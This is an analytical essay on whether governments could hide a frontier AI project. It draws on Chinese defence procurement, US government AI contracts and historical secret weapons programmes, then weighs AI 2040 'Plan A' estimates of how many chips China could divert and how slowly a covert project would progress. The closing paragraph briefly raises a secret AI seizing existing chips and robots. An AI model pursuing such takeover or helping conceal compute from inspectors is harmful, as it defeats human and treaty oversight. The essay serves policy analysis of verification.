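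The contract notices also show how many people learn what the PLA wants. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 organisations that bid for AI-related contracts, of which 2,229 won nothing. The losing bidders had seen the requirements and had little reason to be loyal to the project. Another CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, finds the PLA's published requests "strikingly explicit" even about sensitive space and cyber capabilities, and suggests this is probably how the PLA attracts commercial suppliers. To get the best offer from companies it doesn't know, a military has to tell them what it needs.

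But these notices are poor evidence about a secret frontier project. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million. At about $31,000 per H100, the price used earlier, two years of these contracts would pay for about 17,000 chips. Even state-owned companies, which won the largest contracts, averaged under $750,000 per contract, or 24 chips. The collection leaves out classified purchases, and success in public bidding can lead to invitation-only contracts that nobody publishes. Some public notices also have deliberately vague titles. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, won almost $700,000 for the design and verification of "a Certain Model Algorithm".

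Much of the dispute is about whether fusion makes the Chinese military stronger, which would take the willing cooperation of thousands of companies, while a secret project might need only five. Bureaucracy can keep a start-up from getting a supplier's licence, but it would hardly stop China's leaders from giving one cloud company an order. Involving fewer organisations also lowers the risk of a leak, as compartments do within a single project. Evidence that fusion is unevenly practised therefore does little to reassure a rival worried about a secret project.

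The small number of suitable companies is a more serious limit. Thousands of Chinese businesses can sell the army a drone simulator, but only a few have the chips and engineers to train a frontier model. Rivals already watch those few companies closely and can find the names of the companies' researchers on published papers. Civilian cover is therefore likely to work better for a cluster of 10,000 H100e, which many organisations could plausibly own, than for a cluster of a million.

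### The same questions in the United States

Chinese defence scholars also call the American system fusion, and according to CNAS they still think the United States has the highest level of fusion of any country. The Defense Department has long paid universities and companies for research, and in 2025 it awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Much of the work under these contracts is undisclosed, although the contracts themselves were public.

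The US government is also opening some of its most secure land to commercial AI. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. The last three produced material for nuclear weapons. A classified customer could rent part of a commercial data center there without any change visible to satellites. But rivals know the locations, because the department announced them and invited companies to bid.

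Amazon's expansion of computing for the US government shows how a project can be public while its purpose stays hidden. In November 2025, Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion on the expansion and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, some of it for secret and top-secret work. At the efficiency of the New Carlisle data center, that would power about a million H100 equivalents. Foreign governments can learn the total capacity from the press release, but not what the intelligence agencies will run on it.

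American companies have no general duty to assist the state, as Chinese companies do under China's intelligence law. But the U.S. government can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put its orders ahead of other customers', and surveillance law can force communications companies to hand over data and keep the demand secret. Companies can challenge such demands in court and publicly refuse contracts. In early 2026, Anthropic publicly refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

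Listed companies must also report their finances to investors, but a cluster costing a few billion dollars could disappear into a large cloud company's total spending. Since 1977, US securities law has let the government excuse companies from certain record-keeping duties for national security reasons. The CIA has used a private business as cover for a very visible project before, when it hid a 1970s attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine behind a seabed-mining venture in the name of the billionaire Howard Hughes.

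Employees and reporters are more likely than company accounts to expose American state sponsorship. In 2018 the press revealed that Google was helping the Defense Department analyse drone footage in a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

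## How long earlier secret state programmes stayed hidden

Insiders also did much to expose the secret weapons programmes of the last century. Five of these programmes provide a rough check on the invented probabilities used so far. In each case, a government ran the work itself and closed several detection channels. A programme counts here as exposed when a rival government learns what it is for, even if the public finds out years later.

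### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked their backgrounds, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Most built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, and few knew they were helping to make a bomb. The government hid about $2 billion of spending in the wartime budget. Censors read the mail of scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory, and in June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked newspapers not to mention atomic energy.

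These measures worked against Germany. In August 1945 British officers were holding ten German nuclear scientists in a country house fitted with hidden microphones. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, several of them at first refused to believe it. Germany could have found clues in the *Cleveland Press*, which in March 1944 had described a closed town in New Mexico and named J. Robert Oppenheimer as its head. There is no sign that German intelligence drew the right conclusion.

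The Soviet Union did far better because it had agents inside the programmes. In the autumn of 1941, a source in London told Moscow about British research on an atomic bomb, months before the US Army took charge of the American work. By July 1943 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, was also reading stolen information about American research. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had been spying for Moscow since 1941, joined Los Alamos in 1944.

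Flyorov's letter to Stalin about the missing fission papers is famous, but it wasn't Moscow's first clue. He had noticed that the papers were missing while searching a university library in Voronezh for reactions to his own discovery that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. He couldn't tell from their absence how the Americans were building a weapon or how far they had got.

On 11 August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the historian Michael Gordin, who found that Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems and as a primer for thousands of newly drafted engineers. Moscow had shown its spies' reports to only a few scientists, to protect the spies. A rival may therefore know a secret for years without being able to make full use of it.

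### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. About a year later it founded Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that developed vaccines and other biological products. Its institutes did some real civilian research, and managers gave staff cover stories for the rest. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head who emigrated in 1992, estimated that Biopreparat had employed more than 30,000 people.

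Western governments had suspicions but couldn't confirm them. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that some prominent Western scientists found plausible. Russia's president admitted the military cause only in 1992. The laboratory belonged to the armed forces, not Biopreparat, but the dispute shows how long an innocent explanation can remain credible even when people have died.

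Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris in October 1989. About 16 years after Biopreparat was founded, he told British intelligence that the civilian network was developing weapons. British and American officials then pressed Moscow for access and visited several sites in January 1991. Their Soviet hosts still denied everything, so Britain and the United States knew about the programme well before they could prove it to anyone else.

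### Iraq's enrichment programme

Iraq spent the 1980s trying to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers took part, and that equipment and staff cost perhaps $5–10 billion between 1981 and 1991. They thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

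Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research site, during those years. They checked the material Iraq had declared while researchers worked on enrichment in other buildings there. Iraq's main enrichment method used calutrons, machines that separate uranium atoms by weight with huge electromagnets. The Manhattan Project had used calutrons too, but the United States had abandoned them as inefficient, and Western analysts were mostly looking for more modern equipment.

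Satellite analysts misjudged the large calutron plant at Tarmiya because they saw neither the security nor the power supply they expected of an enrichment plant, according to David Kay, who led some of the later inspections. The plant stood inside a guarded military zone, so it didn't need its own fence, and buried cables brought its electricity from a substation several kilometres away.

Iraq's ambitions were less secret. In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush warned that an Iraqi bomb might be closer than people thought. But *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (New York Times, 1991) shows that outsiders learned about some things, including calutron parts and some centrifuge-making tools, only after the Gulf War.

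The rest came to light only through Iraq's military defeat. The ceasefire terms let inspectors in from 15 May 1991, and an Iraqi defector told American officials about the calutrons around the same time. According to the IAEA history that FAS reproduces, Iraq first tried to hide the entire programme by stripping equipment from Tuwaitha and Tarmiya. IAEA Bulletin (1992) records that soldiers refused to let one team into suspected sites in June. Inspectors later found the calutrons' magnet poles. Iraq produced a much fuller declaration after a high-level visit in July, but kept hiding parts of its centrifuge and weapon-design work. It handed over a large store of documents only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

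### The reactor at Al Kibar

Syria probably began building a reactor near the Euphrates in 2001, with North Korean help. The *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how American intelligence officials found it. They had seen North Korean nuclear specialists meeting senior Syrians, and by 2003 thought the contacts were probably about nuclear work. In 2005 they learned that the two countries had a project in the Dayr az Zawr region. Analysts then searched images of the area and found a large, unidentified building.

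The analysts couldn't tell from the images what the building was for. Syria had put thin outer walls and a false roof over the reactor hall, which disguised its resemblance to the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. The site had no large electricity supply or cooling tower, and its water tank was underground. The analysts also checked older images, but the only sharp ones they had showed a building that already looked finished from outside.

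In the spring of 2007 American officials obtained dozens of ground-level photographs of a building in Syria, some taken inside during construction. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ventilation ducts to satellite images, and could then see that the building contained a reactor. The officials refused to say where the photographs came from. *The New Yorker* reported in 2012 that Israeli agents had copied the crucial material from the computer of Syria's atomic energy chief in Vienna. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

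Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, argued that the United States would soon have identified the reactor anyway. In a speech quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), he said that workers were laying cooling pipes to the river that spring, which would have left little doubt. This is plausible, since the site lacked other equipment that a power station or water treatment plant would have needed. But Hayden was praising his own agency, and the nuclear analyst Jeffrey Lewis, who posted the speech, was suspicious of the account. Lewis also wondered whether Syria had lost its secret by relying on the North Koreans for help it could have found elsewhere.

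The officials were highly confident that the building was a reactor but had only low confidence that it was for weapons. Although they could think of no other use for its plutonium, they had found no plant for extracting it and no work on a warhead. Israel bombed the building without waiting for evidence that would settle the question. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reports that President Assad called the site "a military site under construction".

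### The plant at Fordow

Iran built its second enrichment plant in a mountain tunnel near Qom. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) describes a hall for about 3,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran told the agency about the plant in a letter of 21 September 2009. Western diplomats said Iran wrote only after learning that American, British and French intelligence had found the plant (Heinrich, *IAEA sees risk Iran hiding more nuclear activity*, 2009). The three governments made it public four days after the letter.

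It is hard to say how long the plant had been secret. The IAEA had satellite images showing construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, but Iran said it had allocated the site to its atomic energy organisation only in the second half of 2007. Iran had a reason to prefer a date after March 2007, because that month it had stopped applying a rule that required it to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them. The IAEA considered Iran still bound by the rule.

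The earliest construction at Qom was probably not for enrichment. Paul Brannan, then at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, thought Iran had converted an existing military tunnel. In *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, he put the start of work on the enrichment plant between January 2006 and June 2007. He said in Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) that Iran's military had hundreds of such tunnels, so an analyst could learn very little from a tunnel entrance alone.

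Several governments had given the IAEA detailed information about the plant's design, and it matched what inspectors found in October 2009. A satellite couldn't have seen the layout inside a mountain, so the information probably came from a person or from stolen files. American officials said in 2009 that they had been watching the site for several years. If so, the secret lasted well under three years.

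### What exposed the programmes

| Programme | Size | Main concealment | What exposed its purpose | Time until a rival knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Nearly 129,000 people at peak | Censorship, compartments, secret budget | Soviet spies | About a year at most; Germany never found out |
| Biopreparat | About 30,000 people | Civilian cover, travel limits | A defector | About 16 years |
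| Iraqi enrichment | About 27,000 people | Military zones, buried cables, work at a declared site | Defeat in war, a defector, inspections | About 10 years |
| Al Kibar | One reactor | False walls and roof, remote canyon | Photographs of the interior | About 6 years |
| Fordow | Hall for 3,000 centrifuges | Military tunnel | Design information, source secret | At most about 3 years |

Human sources or stolen material revealed the purpose of the Manhattan Project and Biopreparat, almost certainly that of the Al Kibar reactor, and probably that of Fordow. In Iraq, a defector helped, but inspectors needed access to the sites to learn how large the programme was. Satellite images alone were not enough in any of the five cases, but they were still important. They showed a building that analysts could match with the Syrian photographs, and they contradicted Iran's account of when construction at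 Fordow began.

In *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, Hansen (2011), writing after three decades in US government service, thinks that in many cases only human sources can discover what is happening inside a programme. By the late 1950s American intelligence was convinced that Israel was working on a nuclear bomb, and by the 1980s it estimated that the country had 20 to 30 weapons. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear site, gave a newspaper photographs and information that pointed to between 100 and 200. The programme's size had stayed hidden for about 25 years after its existence leaked.

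### What the detection times imply

The five programmes stayed hidden for a total of about 36 years, counting one year for the Manhattan Project and three for Fordow. Five exposures in 36 years is a risk of about 14 per cent a year, so an average programme had an 86 per cent chance of staying hidden each year. In the earlier example, a state AI project had only a 38.7 per cent chance. At that rate, a project would have a 0.3 per cent chance of staying hidden for six years, as Al Kibar did. Even if rivals actually discovered these programmes in half the recorded time, the yearly chance of staying hidden would be 72 per cent.

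The invented figures may therefore underestimate a government's ability to hide AI development. But five famous cases can't replace those figures. Biopreparat is famous partly because it stayed secret for so long, and none of the five programmes had to buy a hundred thousand chips from a few foreign companies.

The cases also provide a rough check on the insider risk. The example for the smaller AI project implied that each person who knew its purpose had about a one in 2,400 chance of informing a rival in a given year. Historians have identified four Soviet sources at Los Alamos. If about 2,500 people there knew what they were building, for two years on average, the annual rate was one in 1,250. If Biopreparat averaged 15,000 staff over its 16 hidden years and a tenth of them knew its real purpose, one decisive defector would mean an annual rate of one in 24,000.

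That is a twentyfold difference, though the staff numbers are guesses. The most likely reason is that the spies at Los Alamos could meet a courier on a weekend trip, while most Soviet scientists could not travel abroad. Pasechnik defected when he was allowed to travel. A state that controls its citizens' travel may therefore be able to keep a secret that many more people know.

The multiplier is harder to test, because no private firm has tried to hide anything comparable. The nearest example is the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which sold enrichment technology to Iran from 1987. According to Hansen, American intelligence didn't know about the growing cooperation with Iran until 2000, so it stayed hidden for longer than Iraq's own programme did. Khan ran a state laboratory, and how much his government helped the network remains unclear. The network was also small,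 which may explain its success better than any state protection does.

Size alone doesn't explain how long the five programmes stayed hidden either. Fordow was one of the smallest and among the quickest to be discovered, probably because several intelligence services were already watching Iran closely. Biopreparat had thousands of staff and stayed hidden the longest.

### What the cases leave out

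The list leaves out programmes that nobody discovered. If three such programmes had each run for ten years, the estimated yearly risk of exposure would fall from 14 to under 8 per cent. South Africa's nuclear programme came close to being one. Foreign governments suspected the country of wanting a bomb, but it built six, dismantled them and announced this itself in 1993. Hansen cites this as an example of how well concealment can work.

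The list also omits programmes that ended early because someone noticed them. According to Hansen, American intelligence detected India's preparations for nuclear tests in 1982 and 1995, and diplomatic pressure helped to stop the tests both times. Including such cases would raise the estimated risk of detection. Baker reports that the current system for checking that states have no undeclared nuclear sites, which gives inspectors broader access than they had in Iraq, has had no known major failures. However, a programme that completely deceived the inspectors wouldn't be in the record.

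Governments often keep detection dates secret to protect their sources. The United States waited more than seven months after the bombing of Al Kibar to describe the reactor publicly because, officials said, they had feared that publicity would push Syria into retaliating against Israel. One researcher, writing at Good Authority, spent several years in archives and filed declassification requests to learn how accurately governments had assessed foreign nuclear programmes. For recent cases such as Fordow, the public record gives only the latest date by which a rival knew.

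All five programmes were real, so they also can't show how often a source is wrong. In 2003 the United States went to war partly over Iraqi weapons that didn't exist. An informant code-named Curveball had described mobile biological weapons laboratories to German intelligence, and the United States used his claims despite serious doubts about him. A rival that relies more on human sources than on images may catch more secret programmes, but it also has to judge whether those sources are telling the truth.

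Intelligence collection has improved greatly since most of these programmes began. The Manhattan Project ended before anyone had launched a satellite, and the sharp commercial images that can now reveal large data centres did not exist when Iraq built Tarmiya. But governments also learn from being caught. Before its 1998 nuclear tests, India buried cables, worked at night and returned its vehicles to the same places each morning. It also encrypted its messages, and the CIA had no informant who knew about the tests. American analysts may have had images of unusual activity, but they didn't study them in time to give a warning.

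### Nuclear traces and AI traces

A secret AI project would lack some of the traces that exposed nuclear work and leave others that are larger.

| Trace | Nuclear programme | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Material residue | Uranium or plutonium particles | None |
| Power | Under 1 MW for a plant like Fordow; hundreds for the oldest methods | About 10 MW for 10,000 H100e |
| Repeat purchases | Few once the material exists | New chips every few years |
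| Final test | An explosion that sensors can detect | Ordinary computation |
| Product | Radioactive metal | Weights on a few disks |

An AI project leaves no physical residue, which helps it most after someone suspects it. At Iran's declared enrichment plants, inspectors wiped surfaces and found uranium particles containing at most 4.4 per cent of the isotope that a bomb needs, which supported Iran's claim that it had stayed below 5 per cent. Syria demolished Al Kibar and buried what was left, but in 2008 inspectors still found uranium particles there that matched none of its declared stocks. If a government wiped the disks in a data centre and rented the machines to a bank, inspectors would find no residue showing what the chips had computed the year before.

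AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test. Baker describes an international network of 300 stations that detect the waves and airborne particles from a nuclear explosion. A government could test its best model in the building where it trained the model, with no outside sign of the test.

Power is a bigger problem for an AI project. Even at 200 watts per machine, a high estimate, Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges would draw only 0.6 megawatts, less than many hospitals. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* gives an estimate of 751 megawatts for Amazon's New Carlisle site, which is lower than Epoch AI's figure but still over a thousand times as much as Fordow. AI's power demand is closer to that of the wartime plants at Oak Ridge, which had a power station of more than 200 megawatts, though there were no satellites then to photograph them.

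Nuclear plants and AI data centers both need cooling equipment, which can reveal a hidden site. Inspectors at Fordow found a separate building with transformers and water chillers, and Hayden expected the cooling pipes to identify Al Kibar. A rival that found such equipment at a guarded site might not know whether the site housed a nuclear plant or an AI data center.

Chips also age much faster than bomb material. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium stay usable for decades, so a government can make enough, close the plant and stop risking detection there. An AI project's chips fall behind within a few years as better ones appear, and some break. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips and their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, 10,000 chips would cause about 900 interruptions a year, although not every one would require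 a new chip. A sponsor that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying chips, and each purchase gives foreign suppliers and informants another chance to notice the project.

A finished AI model is easier to hide than a nuclear stockpile. National Academies researchers call intelligence from human sources the "surest way" to find hidden nuclear weapons or material, because storing them takes few people and little activity that a rival could intercept. Storing a model's weights takes even fewer people and less activity. A government could keep the weights after shutting down the data center that produced them, but it would again need many chips to run many copies.

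## How large a hidden state AI project could be

Earlier secret programmes give a rough idea of how long a government can hide a project, but not of how many chips it could hide. The main published estimate of that number comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit. It describes a deal, called Plan A, in which the United States and China together slow the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the aim as giving the world time to get ready. The team recommends the plan but doesn't predict that it will happen. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 with the deal and would have arrived in 2030 without it.

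The deal works only if each government knows where nearly all of the other's chips are, so the team estimated how many chips China could keep out of the count.

### The AI 2040 estimate

Under Plan A, the two governments would control who receives new chips, trace the existing ones and move them all to licensed data centers that the other government could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains why the team thinks this is feasible. Inspectors could follow new chips from the few plants that make them. Most existing chips are in data centers too big to hide, and inspectors could use customer records from Nvidia and TSMC to find most of the others.

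The estimate comes from a supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*. It assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China begins an equally competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal. China could then acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent interval) "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The reader gives the median as the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, and a member of the team replies that this is before accounting for detection.

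The range describes how many chips China could take without clear evidence. It probably covers only the diversion of the chips, with the rival getting further chances to find the project once it is running. The team thinks somebody would very probably find a project of about 500,000 H100e by 2040, even without lie detectors or other new technology, though it is less sure of this than of its other conclusions about detection.

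The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so the range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, and the median of 0.75 per cent is 1.5 million. China would have to divert a much larger share of its own chips to reach the median, 7.5 per cent if it owned a tenth of the world's stock. Even with chips as efficient as those Epoch AI expects at Google's Omaha site in late 2028, 1.5 million H100e would draw about 650 megawatts before cooling. The sponsor would need at least 65 sites to keep each one under 10 megawatts.

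Two simpler figures are in circulation, but neither is quite equivalent to the team's estimate. Astral Codex Ten says the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips and treats the other 1.5 per cent as hidden, which is close to the upper end of the team's range. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, say about 99 per cent of AI computing power sits in large data centers that governments could declare. That figure describes where chips are when nobody is hiding them, and a government with a year's warning could move some elsewhere.

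### Why the published figures differ

Koopmanschap and Barten's rough limit of a million unaccounted chips is close to the AI 2040 median mostly by coincidence. Their million is about 5 per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. If the AI 2040 range applied to that stock, and each chip counted as one H100e, China could hide only 20,000 to 280,000 chips. The AI 2040 median is larger only because its scenario has about ten times as many chips.

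| Source | Amount | Who has the chips | Treaty in force | Why they count as hidden or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 0.1–1.4% of world total; median 1.5 million H100e | The Chinese state, after a year of diversion | Yes | Washington has no unambiguous evidence |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 1 million chips | Anyone | No | Public research is unlikely to identify the owner |
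| Epoch AI | 290,000–1.6 million H100e | Chinese buyers of smuggled chips, many of them ordinary firms | No | The chips entered China against American export rules |

A treaty lowers the share that a state can hide, because inspectors can ask for records that public researchers never see, but state sponsorship raises it. Koopmanschap and Barten's limit leaves out chips with a known owner, so it could be too low for a state that takes chips from its own cloud companies.

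How much China could hide also depends on the standard of evidence. Washington might notice that 500,000 chips are missing but be unable to tell whether China has hidden them, lost them or miscounted them. Under the AI 2040 standard, those chips would still count as successfully diverted. China could hide much less from a government willing to act on the discrepancy alone.

Baker and colleagues ask what combination of evidence could give states confidence that nobody has a hidden data center, rather than framing the problem in terms of chips. Their emphasis on human sources and intelligence is useful because an informant can reveal a cluster whose chips never appeared in any record, which chip accounting would miss. But no method they describe could establish that there are no hidden chips at all, so a government considering a treaty also has to know how much damage a small number of them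 could do.

The published range also covers only China. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects that the American and Chinese governments could run larger covert projects than anyone else. The United States has far more chips than China, so the same percentage error in an inspector's count would hide a larger project there, although an American project would probably be more likely to leak.

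### How much slower a small project would be

In the scenario branch with a covert project, China has hidden computing power equal to about 500,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). That is a third of the median estimate and 0.25 per cent of the world total. Roughly half of the world total is used for AI research and development. The team thinks such a project would progress very slowly. Developers need computing power to train models, to run experiments that produce better methods, and increasingly to run AI systems that do the research.

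In simulations with a modified version of the team's forecasting model, a developer whose computing power fell to a tenth and stayed there took about six times as long to get from one level of capability to the next as one whose computing power stayed at the original level. The 80 per cent interval was 3.5 to 8 times.

The model measures capability by effective compute. This is all the computation a developer has put into its models, with each operation weighted by the efficiency of the software at the time:

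growth rate of capability = training speed × software efficiency / effective compute so far

If a developer loses nine tenths of its chips, this growth rate immediately drops tenfold. The rate then partly recovers, because software keeps improving while the total in the denominator grows more slowly. Eventually capability grows as fast as software efficiency. The smaller developer runs fewer experiments, so its software improves more slowly than before, though by less than a factor of ten. It also needs better software to reach any given level of capability with fewer chips, and each improvement is harder to find than the last.

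Write k for the gap in computing power, ε for how strongly research depends on computing power, and β for how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The equations then give

slowdown = k^((ε + β) / (1 + β))

The slowdown is k^ε if ideas don't become harder to find, and approaches the full gap, k, if they rapidly become harder to find. A sixfold slowdown for a tenfold gap implies an exponent of about 0.78. The table applies that exponent to wider gaps, and its ranges come from the 3.5 to 8 interval for the slowdown. The developer with 20 million H100e is hypothetical and has a fifth of the world's research computing power.

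| Hidden project | Compared with | Gap | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | All research computing, 100 million H100e | 200 | 62 (18–120) |
| 500,000 H100e | One developer, 20 million H100e | 40 | 18 (7–28) |
| 1.5 million H100e | All research computing, 100 million H100e | 67 | 26 (10–44) |
| 1.5 million H100e | One developer, 20 million H100e | 13 | 8 (4–10) |

If a leading developer could go from automating AI research to superintelligence in a year, the hidden project would need about 18 years with 500,000 H100e and about 8 with 1.5 million. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team expects a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's chips to need more than a decade. The estimate changes by a factor of more than three depending on whether the hidden project is compared with a single developer or with all the world's research chips. By the formula, a project with 3 million H100e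 would take 15 years if all the world's research chips could do the same work in one year, but only four to five if a single developer with 20 million H100e could. The comparison with a single developer seems closer to how companies work today, since they keep their best methods from each other.

### Whether the rule holds for so wide a gap

Nobody has tested the formula on a 200-fold gap in computing power, or even a tenfold one. It assumes that research responds to computing power in the same way across the whole range, and the write-up of the simulations expresses doubt that this holds even for a tenfold cut made today. In a run where the cut came two years before AI could take over coding, the median slowdown was about fivefold instead of sixfold. With that lower figure, a 200-fold gap slows the project by a factor of about 40 instead of 62.

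The model also treats AI development as one continuous training run, so a developer never has to start again from scratch. Real developers sometimes do, and starting again takes much longer with few chips. A small project may also be unable to run experiments large enough to show whether an idea works at scale. For both reasons, a hidden project would probably be slower than the formula implies.

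*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) provides some independent support for the idea that bigger training runs produce more capable models. It predicts that halving the growth of computing power would halve the growth of AI's time horizon, the length of task a system can complete. The paper tested part of its theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, and the relationship was similar for both families. These results are weaker evidence about how fast a small group of researchers would find new methods, which matters most in the slowdown formula.

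A sponsor would struggle to close the gap later. Under a working treaty it couldn't easily buy more chips, and those it had would wear out. One commenter on AI 2040 believes most chips fail after about five years of use. If a project lost a fifth of its remaining chips each year, 500,000 would shrink to about 54,000 in a decade. The project could store some chips as spares, but it would then start with fewer in use.

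*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether a country can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory. When xAI's cluster of about 100,000 chips was among the largest in America, CSIS judged that China could match it and might keep up as clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000. A secret project is about as concentrated as possible, so comparing it with every chip on Earth overstates its disadvantage. But CSIS expects that if current trends continue, a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030. Colossus 2 already has 1.1 million H100e, so a project of 500,000 would be well short of the frontier before the scenario's deal begins.

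The total amount of computation is still large. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader recalls that the fictional company in the same team's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, used 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to produce a superhuman system, with its chips running at 30 per cent of their peak. At that efficiency, 500,000 H100e would take eight and a half years to perform the same number of operations, and 1.5 million would take just under three. The 4 × 10²⁸ figure comes from fiction, and the hidden project would also need computing power for experiments. Still, a project of this size could not be dismissed for lack of raw computing power.

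### Leaked and stolen methods

The formula assumes that the hidden project makes its own software improvements. In practice, the project could read published papers and steal what companies didn't publish. If every outside improvement reached the project immediately, the same equations imply that its capability would eventually grow as fast as everyone else's and remain a fixed distance behind, as long as neither side added chips.

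How far a hidden project lags depends on how quickly software improves. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year, meaning that the computation needed for the same result falls by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that pace, a 200-fold disadvantage in chips amounts to a delay of about four years. If regulators held progress to 1.5 times a year, the delay would be about 13 years.

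Plan A gets most of its progress from additional chips and tries to hold back new methods because, as *Additional research for Plan A* explains, algorithms diffuse to covert projects and computing power doesn't. Adding declared chips would also widen the gap in computing power between declared and covert projects every year. Yet the plan requires companies to publish their research, which would give their methods to a covert project. Plan A's team replies that companies will invest less in new methods if they can't keep them to themselves.

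Several commenters on AI 2040 find this too optimistic. One says that the first company to use a new method would still gain an advantage, even if it had to publish the method. Another cites a podcast in which a member of the team accepted that regulation, more than transparency, would have to slow algorithmic progress. A third doubts that such regulation could slow progress by more than half, and gives the example of an overworked American regulator trying to decide whether a small improvement in an Indian chatbot breaks the rules. If the third commenter is right, the four-year delay would become about eight and a half years.

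Stealing a finished model would help less than continually stealing methods. The sixfold slowdown already assumes the smaller developer keeps the best model it had before the cut, so a thief would only save the time it would otherwise spend catching up. Astral Codex Ten says the licensed data centers would have connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. To steal its own companies' models, China would need to get them past those controls while American auditors watched.

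### When training needs fewer chips

Falling computing needs are a bigger problem for the treaty than for the comparison with rivals. If efficiency improved 3.5 times a year for five years, a training run that first required 500,000 H100e would need fewer than 1,000. Inspectors might never find a cluster that small. Astral Codex Ten concedes that once people can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's hardware, no deal that relies on checking can work. It gives this as one reason not to make the slowdown last for many decades.

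A sudden leap would leave even less time. Some readers think researchers will probably discover a learning method that needs far less computation than today's methods, perhaps one closer to how the brain learns. One of them puts the computing power of a human brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the same as an H100. By that measure, even 500,000 hidden chips could match the computing power of half a million brains. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, and a project with enough chips would still need the right learning method.

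*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* responds that breakthroughs that work with far less computing power than the frontier uses have been rare, and that a reason to expect more of them under Plan A would be more worrying. Their past rarity is reasonable evidence about the next few years, but weaker evidence about the decade or more that the deal has to last, especially since the plan would put very large numbers of capable AI systems to work on research. Such a breakthrough would also reach both governments. As a commenter points out, each could then secretly run superintelligent systems, so the deal would survive only if both were afraid to do so.

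### A treaty that holds everyone else back

A slow project can still take the lead if everyone else has stopped. In Plan A, the declared projects reach the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s and pause there until around 2040. If they reached that level in 2035 and the hidden project was four years behind, it would catch up in 2039 and could then move ahead while they were still paused. But it would have to do so largely on its own, because the pause would also cut off many of the methods it had been getting from others.

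The team accepts that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain a real one under the complete shutdown that some critics prefer. Over ten years of a shutdown, such a project might make its software 10 to 100 times more efficient and come within a few years of automating AI research, while governments were still negotiating how to restart. The commenter who proposed the shutdown, which would include destroying chip plants and lithography machines, thinks a secret AI would be more dangerous under Plan A because it could try to take over existing chips and robots. After a shutdown, the commenter argues, there would be few computers or robots to take over, so the AI would have to build its own factories and drones, which satellites would detect.

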